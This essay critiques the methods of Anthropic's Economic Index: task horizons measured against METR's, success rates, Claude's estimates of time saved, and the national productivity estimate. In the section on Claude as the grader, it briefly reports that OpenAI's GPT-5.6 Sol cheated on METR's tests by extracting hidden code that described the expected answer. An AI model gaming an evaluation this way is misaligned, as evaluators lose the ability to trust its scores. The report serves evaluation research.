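Anthropic expressed the relationship between success and task length as a "task horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes, because the horizon measures difficulty by how long people take.

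To get its own version, Anthropic plotted the success rate of each O*NET task against the estimated time a person would need to do it alone, then fitted a straight line. The line crossed 50 percent at 3.5 hours for the API and at about 19 hours for Claude.ai.

The 19-hour figure for Claude.ai is an extrapolation. The average conversation there involved a task of 3.1 hours, and the researchers had to extend the line well past their data to reach 50 percent success. If the line runs from 67 percent at 3.1 hours to 50 percent at 19 hours, success falls by about one percentage point per hour. A fall of 1.5 points per hour would put the 50 percent mark at 14 hours, and a fall of 0.8 points would put it at 24. The line might also bend. The figure describes how slowly success declines over the task lengths people bring to Claude, but it is poor evidence that Claude can do half of all 19-hour jobs.

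API records involved tasks averaging 1.7 hours and succeeded 49 percent of the time, yet the fitted line stays above 50 percent for all tasks shorter than 3.5 hours. The most likely explanation is that the fit weights every O*NET task equally, regardless of how many records it has. If some very common tasks fail often, they lower the overall success rate but barely move the line. Records that match no task may also contribute to the discrepancy, since the fit excludes them.

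A straight line fitted to individual records would pass through the average record, so it would cross 50 percent below 1.7 hours. The 3.5-hour horizon therefore applies to a typical kind of API task, and the horizon for a typical API request is probably less than half as long.

### How METR measures horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a regularly updated page with the method and results. METR tests every model on the same set of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

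Each model then tries each task six times, with tools but without human help, and software scores the results. METR fits an S-shaped curve to predict the chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

When a model has a 50 percent chance of success at a given task length, its chance on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

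When the January report came out, METR's time horizon was about 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that its API horizon is nearly twice METR's for the same model, and that its Claude.ai horizon is far longer still.

METR's own numbers are quite uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Sonnet 4.5, the horizon could then be anywhere from about 50 minutes to 4.6 hours, a range that includes Anthropic's API figure. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the growth rate of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent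 in every version of the analysis.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 2. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

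### METR's measurements during 2026

METR's tasks soon became too short to measure the newest models reliably. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. For example, correcting a modelling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the times humans would need for many of them were guesses. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's 19-hour figure is longer than METR's test could reliably measure at that point.

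On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be twenty times the figure for Sonnet 4.5, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

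The models did less well on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

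### Why real use and the benchmark disagree

Anthropic offers selection as one reason its time horizons are longer than METR's. METR assigns the tasks, but users choose what to bring to Claude, and people who expect Claude to fail at something may not ask, which raises the success rate. The effect is probably largest for long tasks, because explaining a big job takes effort and gives people more reason to be selective. The success rate then falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Some people turn to Claude only when they are stuck, which would lower the success rate, but Claude estimated that 88 percent of chat users could have done the task themselves.

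Users also split long tasks into steps. Someone writing a long report with Claude may ask for an outline, correct it, then ask for one part at a time and catch mistakes as they appear. If this goes well, the chat counts as a success on one long task, even though Claude never worked for long without correction. The Claude.ai horizon therefore measures what a person and Claude can do together, unlike METR's, which measures what a model can do alone.

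The API records are closer to METR's setup in this respect, but each record covers only one exchange, which probably lowers both the success rates and the time estimates and so shortens the horizon.

Anthropic also warns that a better model might not produce a longer horizon in its data, because people may bring it harder versions of the same tasks. The February 2026 sample contains some evidence that people match the model to the task. Paying Claude.ai users used the more capable Opus models for 55 percent of computing tasks and 45 percent of educational ones. The share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API for every extra $10 in the hourly wage attached to a task. If people give a stronger model harder work, its success rate will understate how much it has improved.

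New users can hide this effect by bringing easier tasks. The average Claude.ai task in February took a person about two minutes less than in November, and the schooling needed to understand the prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. A rise in the success rate between editions of the report could therefore come from a better model or from easier questions.

### Claude as the grader

Claude grades its own success, which probably makes the horizons too long. Long tasks usually have more places where a mistake can go unnoticed, so Claude may miss more mistakes in them, which would again make the measured success rate fall too slowly as tasks get longer. Claude also estimates how long each task would take a human. If its estimates were all twice the true time, the real API horizon would be 1.75 hours, slightly below METR's figure.

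Success is hard to judge even with automatic tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review before it settles the scores. Anthropic has no such human review for the conversations in the Index.

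Work can also pass an automatic test without being good enough to use. AI systems scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Claude can consider more than a test checks when it grades work, but it has to grade code without running it.

Some evidence suggests that models are worse than people at judging quality when an answer can't be checked. Newsroom America reports that models fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments, a task in METR's November update. That task is very different from judging whether Claude fixed a spreadsheet, so the result is only weak evidence about the accuracy of Claude's success ratings. Still, it suggests treating the ratings for advice, writing and analysis more cautiously than those for code with a visible error message.

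### Evidence from work inside AI companies

AI companies have also begun to publish success rates for tasks their own staff hand to AI, as OpenAI did in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

This is close to the API horizon that Anthropic calculated for November 2025, when most of its sample ran on a much weaker model. OpenAI's research tasks may be harder than most of what people send to Claude. But generous grading or inflated time estimates in Anthropic's data would produce the same result.

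*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. It measures the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, at an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent. That horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment, while estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. One objection is that the 80 percent standard is very sensitive to impossible tasks, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect model could not do better than 80 percent.

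A smaller test also found a gap between benchmarks and real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In all three cases, AI did worse on real work than its benchmark results suggest, while Anthropic's data seem to show the opposite. The most plausible reason is that Claude's users choose and supervise their tasks, and Claude grades the results. Anthropic's longer time horizons are therefore weak evidence that METR underestimated Sonnet 4.5. The finding that success falls as tasks get longer is more believable, because METR also found this using a fixed set of tasks and measured human completion times.

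### Opposite patterns across countries and US states

When Anthropic compares places instead of tasks, success rates are lower in countries where prompts need more schooling to understand, but the opposite is true across US states. The comparison covers countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample and states with at least 100.

Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries attempt harder tasks and so fail more often. This fits the small decline in success from 70 to 66 percent across tasks. The mix of uses may also contribute, because coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, and homework problems often have known answers and include all the information Claude needs.

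For the states, the researchers checked whether schooling was standing in for something else. They took nine other variables into account:

- GDP per capita
- AI autonomy and the share of automated use
- the shares of work and coursework
- the time the task takes with and without AI
- whether a conversation holds several tasks
- whether the user could have done the task alone

The report removed the part of both schooling and success that these variables could predict, then compared what was left. The positive relationship across states was no longer statistically significant. States with more demanding prompts may have higher incomes or use Claude more for work, which could explain their higher success rates.

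This doesn't rule out an effect of schooling. With only about 50 states to compare, nine overlapping controls can easily make a real relationship too noisy to detect. Some of the controls, such as the time a task takes, are also part of what makes it hard, so adjusting for them removes some of the effect the comparison is supposed to find.

Neither pattern shows whether better-educated people get better results from Claude. Suppose graduates succeed more often than other people in every country, but everyone in countries with many graduates brings much harder tasks. Countries with more graduates would then have lower success rates, even though graduates did better within each country.

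### Do people get better at using Claude?

In Anthropic's February 2026 data, the conversations of users who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were successful about 5 percentage points more often than those of newer users.

| What the comparison holds constant | Advantage of longer-term users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 points |
| O*NET task and request cluster | about 3 points |
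| The above, plus model, type of use and country | about 4 points |

Anthropic's summary of the edition also gives the advantage as 10 percent. A five-point advantage would equal 10 percent only if newer users succeeded about half the time, well below the 67 percent average for November. Either the success rate had fallen by February or the rounding is rough.

The 3-point figure comes from comparing longer-term and newer users within each narrow cluster of requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and combining the results. About 2 of the original 5 points therefore come from what longer-term users ask for.

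This is slightly surprising, because longer-term users bring tasks that need more schooling, and such tasks tend to succeed a little less often. The most typical requests from longer-term users include AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users are more likely to ask for a haiku or a sports score. Perhaps people learn which demanding tasks Claude handles well and stop bringing the others.

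Anthropic favors learning by doing as the explanation for the remaining advantage. People who use Claude for months may learn to give it the right background, ask for one thing at a time, and spot a bad answer early. Longer-term users do work through tasks with Claude over several rounds more often than newer users, and they hand over whole tasks less often.

But the people who signed up early may have been different from the start. Many were probably more technical, and may have written clearer instructions than later users from their first day. Comparing people within the same task doesn't remove this difference, because two people can explain the same task very differently.

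Some people also gave up on Claude and are missing from the data, which can raise the average success rate even if nobody learns anything. If half of a group of new users succeed 75 percent of the time and the other half succeed 55 percent of the time, the average is 65 percent. If half of the less successful users then leave within six months, the average for those who remain is about 68 percent. This 3-point gain is as large as the one Anthropic found within the same task.

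Following the same people from their first week would show whether their own success rates rise. The researchers would still need to account for new models, because someone who joined in August 2025 had access to a much better Claude by February.

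## How much time Claude saves on a task

Anthropic calculates a speedup for each conversation by dividing Claude's estimate of the time a professional would need alone by its estimate of the time the person spent with Claude. A one-hour job that takes ten minutes with Claude has a speedup of 6.

Both estimates are based on Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). For the time without Claude, Claude had to imagine a professional who already has the right skills, tools and background information. For the time with Claude, it had to estimate how long the person spent typing, reading, thinking and reviewing the output.

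Dividing the average time without Claude by the average time with it gives a speedup of about 12 on Claude.ai (3.1 hours over 15 minutes) and about 20 on the API (1.7 hours over 5 minutes). These are ratios of averages, which can differ from the average of the individual speedups. For example, if Claude cuts one task from 10 minutes to 5 and another from 300 minutes to 15, the speedups are 2 and 20, which average 11. But the ratio of the average times is 15.5 (155 minutes over 10), because the long task counts for more.

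The API figure is also hard to interpret. When a company's software sends Claude a request, there may be nobody typing or reading, so it isn't clear whose time Claude's five-minute estimate refers to.

Dividing the February 2026 time estimates that Fan and Nguyen list for five tasks shows how speedups vary:

| Task | Person alone | With Claude | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify existing software | 3.54 hours | 17.8 minutes | 11.9 |
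| Help students with coursework | 2.82 hours | 17.6 minutes | 9.6 |
| Write press releases | 1.54 hours | 14.5 minutes | 6.4 |
| Advise on drug interactions | 1.19 hours | 10.4 minutes | 6.9 |
| Answer customer questions | 0.35 hours | 3.4 minutes | 6.2 |

The time people need without Claude varies tenfold across these tasks, but the time they need with Claude varies only about fivefold. The two longest tasks therefore have the largest speedups.

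Anthropic's earlier study of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations found much lower numbers. The average task would have taken 1.4 hours without Claude, and Claude reduced the time by about 80 percent, a fivefold speedup. Part of the difference probably arises because the study used the median estimate for each O*NET task. A few very long jobs can raise a mean a lot but barely affect a median.

### Larger speedups for harder prompts

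On Claude.ai, Claude sped up tasks by a factor of about 9 when understanding the prompt required a high-school education (12 years of schooling) and about 12 when it required a college degree (16 years). The speedup was larger on the API at every level of schooling. Anthropic concludes that AI raises productivity more in work that requires more education, and notes that white-collar workers are also more likely to use AI.

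The difference looks smaller when measured as the share of time saved. A speedup of 9 saves 89 percent of the time, cutting an hour's work to just under 7 minutes. A speedup of 12 saves 92 percent, cutting the hour to 5 minutes.

Claude also succeeds slightly less often on harder prompts, which could cancel the advantage. To check, one can multiply the success rate by the natural logarithm of the speedup, the measure of time savings in Anthropic's productivity estimates. Every doubling of the speedup adds the same amount to this logarithm, whether from 1 to 2 or from 6 to 12.

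- College level: 0.66 × ln 12 ≈ 1.64
- High-school level: 0.70 × ln 9 ≈ 1.54

The college-level tasks still lead, but by about 7 percent instead of 13 percent. Their lead would disappear only if their success rate fell below 62 percent. The calculation is approximate because the 70 percent success rate is for prompts below high-school level. If high-school-level prompts succeed slightly less often, the actual lead is slightly larger.

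How failures are counted matters more. The formula assumes that a failed attempt neither saves nor wastes time. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that a task may consist of smaller parts, and a worker may use AI only for the parts where it works. But if every failure forced the person to start again without AI, an hour of high-school-level work would take about 25 minutes on average: nearly 7 minutes with Claude, plus 18 minutes for the 30 percent of attempts that fail. College-level work would also take about 25 minutes: 5 with Claude, plus about 20 for the 34 percent that fail. The speedup would be about 2.4 at both levels, and the advantage of harder prompts would disappear. This assumption is too harsh, because a failed attempt often leaves something usable, but it shows that the advantage depends on failures wasting little time.

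### How Anthropic tested the time estimates

Anthropic first checked whether Claude gave consistent estimates of how long a task would take without AI. It worded the question several ways, using 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The correlations between the estimates were 0.89 to 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). This shows that small changes in wording have little effect on the estimates, but Claude could still be consistently wrong.

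The second test compared Claude's estimates with real working times. Anthropic took 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects that tracked their work in JIRA, a task-management program. The records included how long the developers expected each task to take and how long it actually took. Claude made its estimates from only the title and description of each task.

| Agreement with recorded times | Developers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
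|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rankings | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of times on a logarithmic scale | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' own. That is fair for the rankings, but the gap is much wider for the times. Giving Claude ten example tasks with their real times raised the correlation for times only from 0.46 to 0.48 and lowered the correlation for rankings to 0.39. Still, Claude had far less information than the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

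Claude tended to overestimate the time needed for short tasks and underestimate it for long ones, and it overestimated more often than not. If harder prompts usually come with longer tasks, the estimated speedup would be too high for easy prompts and too low for hard ones. The real difference in speedup could then be larger than reported.

The test covered only software tasks, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the estimates for legal letters or lesson plans. It also checked only the estimates of how long tasks take without AI. Anthropic reports no comparison between Claude's estimates of the time people spend with it and the time they actually spent, although the speedup is calculated from both the time with AI and the time without it.

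Fan and Nguyen compared about 3,200 tasks that appeared in both the November 2025 and February 2026 data and found a correlation of 0.80 between the two sets of estimated hours saved. The estimates are therefore fairly stable over time, but they may still be inaccurate.

### What randomised trials have found

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The developers completed 246 tasks. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, then compared how long the tasks took with and without it.

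The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The projects were unusually hard for AI, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the paper warns against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects.

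In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4 percent less for 47 new developers. Both results are uncertain enough to be compatible with no saving.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial missed tasks like these, where the speedup would be tenfold, close to Claude's typical estimate.

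Trials in other kinds of work have found moderate time savings. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), designers and product managers finished their tasks about 20 percent faster with Figma Make, a tool that turns written instructions into designs. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) tested 13 clinical research coordinators, who copied details from medical trial plans into a spreadsheet. When AI filled in the spreadsheet first, the median time, including checking and correcting the entries, fell by 40 percent.

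AI can make very small tasks take longer. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested 24 simple tasks and found that AI slowed people down on five, such as naming the colour made by mixing white and black. But AI reduced mental effort on 17, so people may have a good reason to use it even when it saves no time.

The largest saving, 56 percent, comes from an older trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports this figure and notes that the early trials tested tools that completed code or answered questions, before agents could take on whole jobs. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that participants in the Copilot trial underestimated their gain, guessing about 35 percent.

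Converting the results into speedups makes them easier to compare with Claude's estimates:

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers, early 2025 | +19% | 0.8 |
| Some of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | 1.2 |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | 1.0 |
| Product design | −20% | 1.3 |
| Clinical trial documents | −40% | 1.7 |
| GitHub Copilot | −56% | 2.3 |

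None of these trials found a speedup near 9 or 12 times. Part of the gap arises because people bring Claude the jobs they expect it to speed up, while a trial also includes jobs where AI helps little. The trials therefore don't prove that Claude's estimates are wrong for the conversations it read. But they also count everything a person does to finish the job, and a transcript leaves much of that out.

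### Work outside the conversation

The question about how long a task takes with Claude covers some work outside the chat, such as running code or putting advice into practice. Claude has to guess how long that work took, because the transcript doesn't show it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for the time people spend checking Claude's work, refining it or returning to it in another session.

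Leaving out even a little of this time can change the speedup a lot, because the time with Claude is short. In the invented example of the dental practice, the office manager would need 40 minutes alone and 5 with Claude, a speedup of 8. If the manager also spends 15 minutes checking the new totals against last month's, the speedup falls to 2. For the average Claude.ai task, an extra half hour would lower the speedup from 12 to about 4.

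Some of the extra work also falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data on 22,000 developers from the software company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The review misreports the result of METR's second trial, so its summary of the Faros data may also contain errors. The data also can't show that AI caused the increases.

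The comparison with a competent professional can bias the speedup in either direction. A specialist may be much faster than the professional Claude assumes, which makes the real saving smaller. The saving may be larger for the 12 percent of Claude.ai users who Claude estimated couldn't have done the task themselves. They would have had to find someone, explain the problem and wait, and the speedup includes none of that time.

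### Work that people would not have done otherwise

The speedup assumes that people would have done the same task without Claude. METR (2026) explains why this matters with the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and spends an hour on each document or code change. Without AI, the engineer finishes four of each. If AI halves the time for code changes, the engineer finishes four documents and eight code changes.

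With AI, the work the engineer used to do in an eight-hour day would take six hours, a speedup of 1.33. The work the engineer does in a day now would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5. The increase in the value of the engineer's work is somewhere between the two, because the engineer makes the extra code changes only now that they take less time. Claude's estimates are more like the higher figure, because they start from the work people do with AI.

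The gap widens as AI gets faster. In METR's example, a code change that used to take five hours now takes one. The work people did before AI speeds up by a factor of 1.67, the work they do with AI speeds up by a factor of 3, and the value of the work rises by a factor of 2.24. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value job that someone does only because AI has made it quick.

METR (2026) also tried Anthropic's method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR worked out the time with AI from the times at which people typed messages. The speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest speedup usually had more than two agents working at once.

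METR treats these numbers as a rough upper limit. In most of 34 test cases, the AI model estimated that the work would take longer than people did. When several staff members estimated their own speedups, every estimate was lower than the model's. One person also reviewed eight code changes and judged that three and a half of them would not have happened without AI. Those changes made up about 47 percent of the estimated time. Epoch AI treats its own AI-judged estimates of time saved as an upper limit for a similar reason, because engineers without AI would build less or build something different.

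METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was that AI made them 3 times as fast, but the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. These are self-reports, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about that result.

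## How the national productivity estimate was made, and why it was cut

In November 2025, Anthropic used Claude's estimates of time saved to calculate that US labour productivity (output per hour of work) would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster if everyone adopted the AI models of the time over the next ten years. In the January 2026 report, Anthropic got the same figure from new data, then lowered it to account for tasks at which Claude fails.

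| Estimate | Extra growth a year | Extra output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings alone | 1.8 points | about 20% |
| Adjusted for failures, Claude.ai data | 1.2 points | about 13% |
| Adjusted for failures, API data | 1.0 points | about 10% |

The adjustment cuts the Claude.ai estimate by a third and the API estimate by 44 percent, so "halved" fairly describes only the API estimate.

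### From time saved to national output

The calculation starts with the natural logarithm of the speedup for each O*NET task. For a task that Claude makes five times as fast, this is about 1.6. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample get zero.

Anthropic then weights each task by how much paid work goes into it. Claude estimates what share of an occupation's time the task takes up, and US labour statistics give the occupation's share of all wages. For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. If programmers earned 1 percent of all US wages (an invented figure) and Claude made this task five times as fast, the speedup would add 0.23 × 0.01 × 1.6, or about 0.37 percent, to the country's output per hour.

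Adding up all the tasks gives a total of about 0.18, and spreading that over ten years gives 1.8 percentage points a year. The total would be the same if AI made about 11 percent of the country's paid work five times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Software developers account for 19 percent of the gain, general and operations managers for about 6 percent, and market research and marketing specialists for 5 percent. Restaurants, construction and retail add little, mostly because few of their tasks appear in Claude conversations.

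Adding up the savings this way relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. It holds that a small productivity gain in one part of a competitive economy raises total productivity in proportion to what the economy spends on that part. If a task accounts for 1 percent of spending and becomes 1 percent more efficient, total productivity rises by about 0.01 percent. The theorem applies to small gains, but one can treat a fivefold speedup as a long series of them and add them up with a logarithm. This works only if the task's share of spending stays the same while the task gets faster and cheaper.

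Anthropic also converts the result into total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Workers receive about 60 percent of US income, so 1.8 points of labour productivity correspond to about 1.1 points of TFP. The other 0.7 points, about two fifths of the total, come from capital deepening, or more investment in equipment and software per worker. Anthropic assumes that this investment will follow once AI makes workers more productive.

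US labour productivity has grown by 1.8 percent a year since 2019, so TIME and others could report that AI might double the rate. Anthropic writes that even 1 extra point a year would bring back the growth rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s. This is less clear for total factor productivity (TFP). One point of labour productivity growth is equivalent to 0.6 points of TFP growth, which would raise the 2015–2024 TFP average from 0.7 to 1.3 percent a year, still below the 1995–2004 average of 1.6 percent.

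### The adjustment for failed tasks

Anthropic cut its first estimate in response to criticism that the estimate ignored reliability. For each task, it multiplied the logarithm of the speedup by the success rate, as judged by Claude. A fivefold speedup with a 67 percent success rate therefore counts the same as a speedup of just under threefold that always works.

Multiplying 1.8 by Claude's 67 percent success rate on Claude.ai gives the reported 1.2. On the API, where Claude succeeded 49 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.9, slightly below the 1.0 that Anthropic reports. The national estimate weights tasks by wages instead of by the number of requests, and Claude probably succeeds more often on the tasks with the most weight than on the average API record. The API figure may still be too low, since grading one exchange at a time makes unfinished work look like failure.

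The adjustment doesn't fully address the criticism, which Anthropic describes as a worry that workers have to check what AI produces. They have to check the good answers as well as the bad ones, but multiplying by a success rate adds no time for checking.

Time spent checking Claude's work could lower the estimate more than failures. For the average Claude.ai task, an extra half hour of checking would lower the logarithm of the speedup from 2.5 to 1.4, a cut of 43 percent. If every task were like the average one, this would lower the estimate from 1.8 points to about 1.0, before any allowance for failure.

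### Bottlenecks within a job

Another criticism is that speeding up part of a job may not help much if the rest is just as necessary. A teacher who plans lessons faster with AI still spends the same hours with students.

Anthropic tested this with a standard formula. Its key parameter, the elasticity of substitution or σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks depend on each other and the slow ones limit the whole job. When σ is above 1, a worker can gain by specialising in whatever AI does best. When σ equals 1, the formula gives the same result as the original calculation.

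Take a job in which AI makes half of the working time four times as productive and leaves the other half as it was. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, output rises by a factor of

(0.5 × 4^ρ + 0.5 × 1^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the result is 1/(0.125 + 0.5) = 1.6. At σ = 1, where ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of 4, which is 2. Anthropic's national results follow the same pattern:

| σ | Output of the example job | Extra national growth a year, before adjusting for failures |
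|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.7 to 0.9 points |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.8 points |
| 1.5 | 2.17 times | 2.2 to 2.6 points |

Adjusting for failures as well lowers the estimate at σ = 0.5 to 0.8 points a year for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. The adjustment matters much less here than at σ = 1, because the work that AI doesn't speed up already limits the overall gain. Over ten years, 0.6 points a year would raise output per hour by about 6 percent, less than a third of the original gain.

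The formula may cut the estimate too much at σ = 0.5, though. As Anthropic describes it, the formula keeps the share of time spent on each task fixed, so the worker in the example still spends half the day on the part that AI has sped up. A real worker would probably move some of that time to the slow part. If the job needed both parts in fixed proportions, with no substitution, eight hours of work would now take five (four for the slow part and one for the fast part), so the worker could produce 8/5, or 1.6 times, as much. Anthropic's formula gives the same result at σ = 0.5. But if the worker can move time between tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises to about 1.78 times its original level.

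The estimate could be too high because Anthropic applies the formula only within occupations, then adds up the occupations as before. If software developers produce twice as much code but the people who test, sell and install it can't keep up, the estimate doesn't account for that bottleneck.

### The 200-conversation threshold

Anthropic counts a task in the national estimate if it appears often enough in Claude usage, then assumes that every worker in the country who does the task will get the same saving. Use beyond that threshold doesn't change the task's weight, so the estimate depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

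The November 2025 study used 100,000 conversations and, for privacy reasons, counted only tasks that appeared at least 15 times. The January report used a million conversations and counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. In a footnote, Anthropic says it chose this threshold because it reproduces the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Counting every task that appears at least 15 times in the million conversations would give roughly 5 points a year, which would raise output per hour by about 63 percent in a decade.

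The January result shows only that some threshold close to the old one gives the old number. Anthropic describes this as replicating its earlier finding, but a replication would require fixing the threshold before looking at the result. The old threshold of 15 in 100,000 is equivalent to 150 in a million, and Anthropic reports no result for 150.

The API result is better evidence, because Anthropic chose the threshold to fit the Claude.ai data and then also got 1.8 from the API data. However, API use covers a narrower set of tasks, which lowers the estimate, and has larger speedups, which raise it, and these two effects happened to cancel out.

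The right threshold is hard to choose because a task that appears 15 times in a million conversations could be one that Claude does well but few people have tried, or one that a few people tried once and gave up on. Moving the threshold changes the estimate more than correcting for failures and bottlenecks does. The size of the cut for failures is more reliable than the starting figure, since a success rate of about two thirds would take about a third off any starting total.

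### What else the estimate assumes

The annual estimate depends as much on Anthropic's assumption that full adoption takes ten years as on the total gain. The same gain spread over twenty years would add 0.9 percentage points a year.

The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in February 2026 that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots, that some had abandoned their trials, and that firms would probably have to reorganise to use AI well. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) likewise find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing fast.

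Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Anthropic assumes that the abilities of AI models stay at their late-2025 level for the whole decade, an assumption that was out of date within months. The estimate leaves out new kinds of work that AI might create and any effect of AI on the pace of scientific discovery. It also leaves out the reorganisation of firms, although Anthropic points out that the largest gains from electricity and computers came from reorganising production, not from doing old tasks faster.

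Anthropic therefore presents the 1.8 points as an exercise based on current use, not as a forecast. It suggests the figure could be a rough lower bound as models improve. This is less convincing because the estimated time savings are far larger than any found in randomised trials.

### Anthropic's September 2026 scenarios

Anthropic's economists replaced several of these assumptions later in the year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 and lets AI improve, spread at different speeds and create new tasks. It presents three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

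| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker's part in the task | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
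| GDP growth a year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

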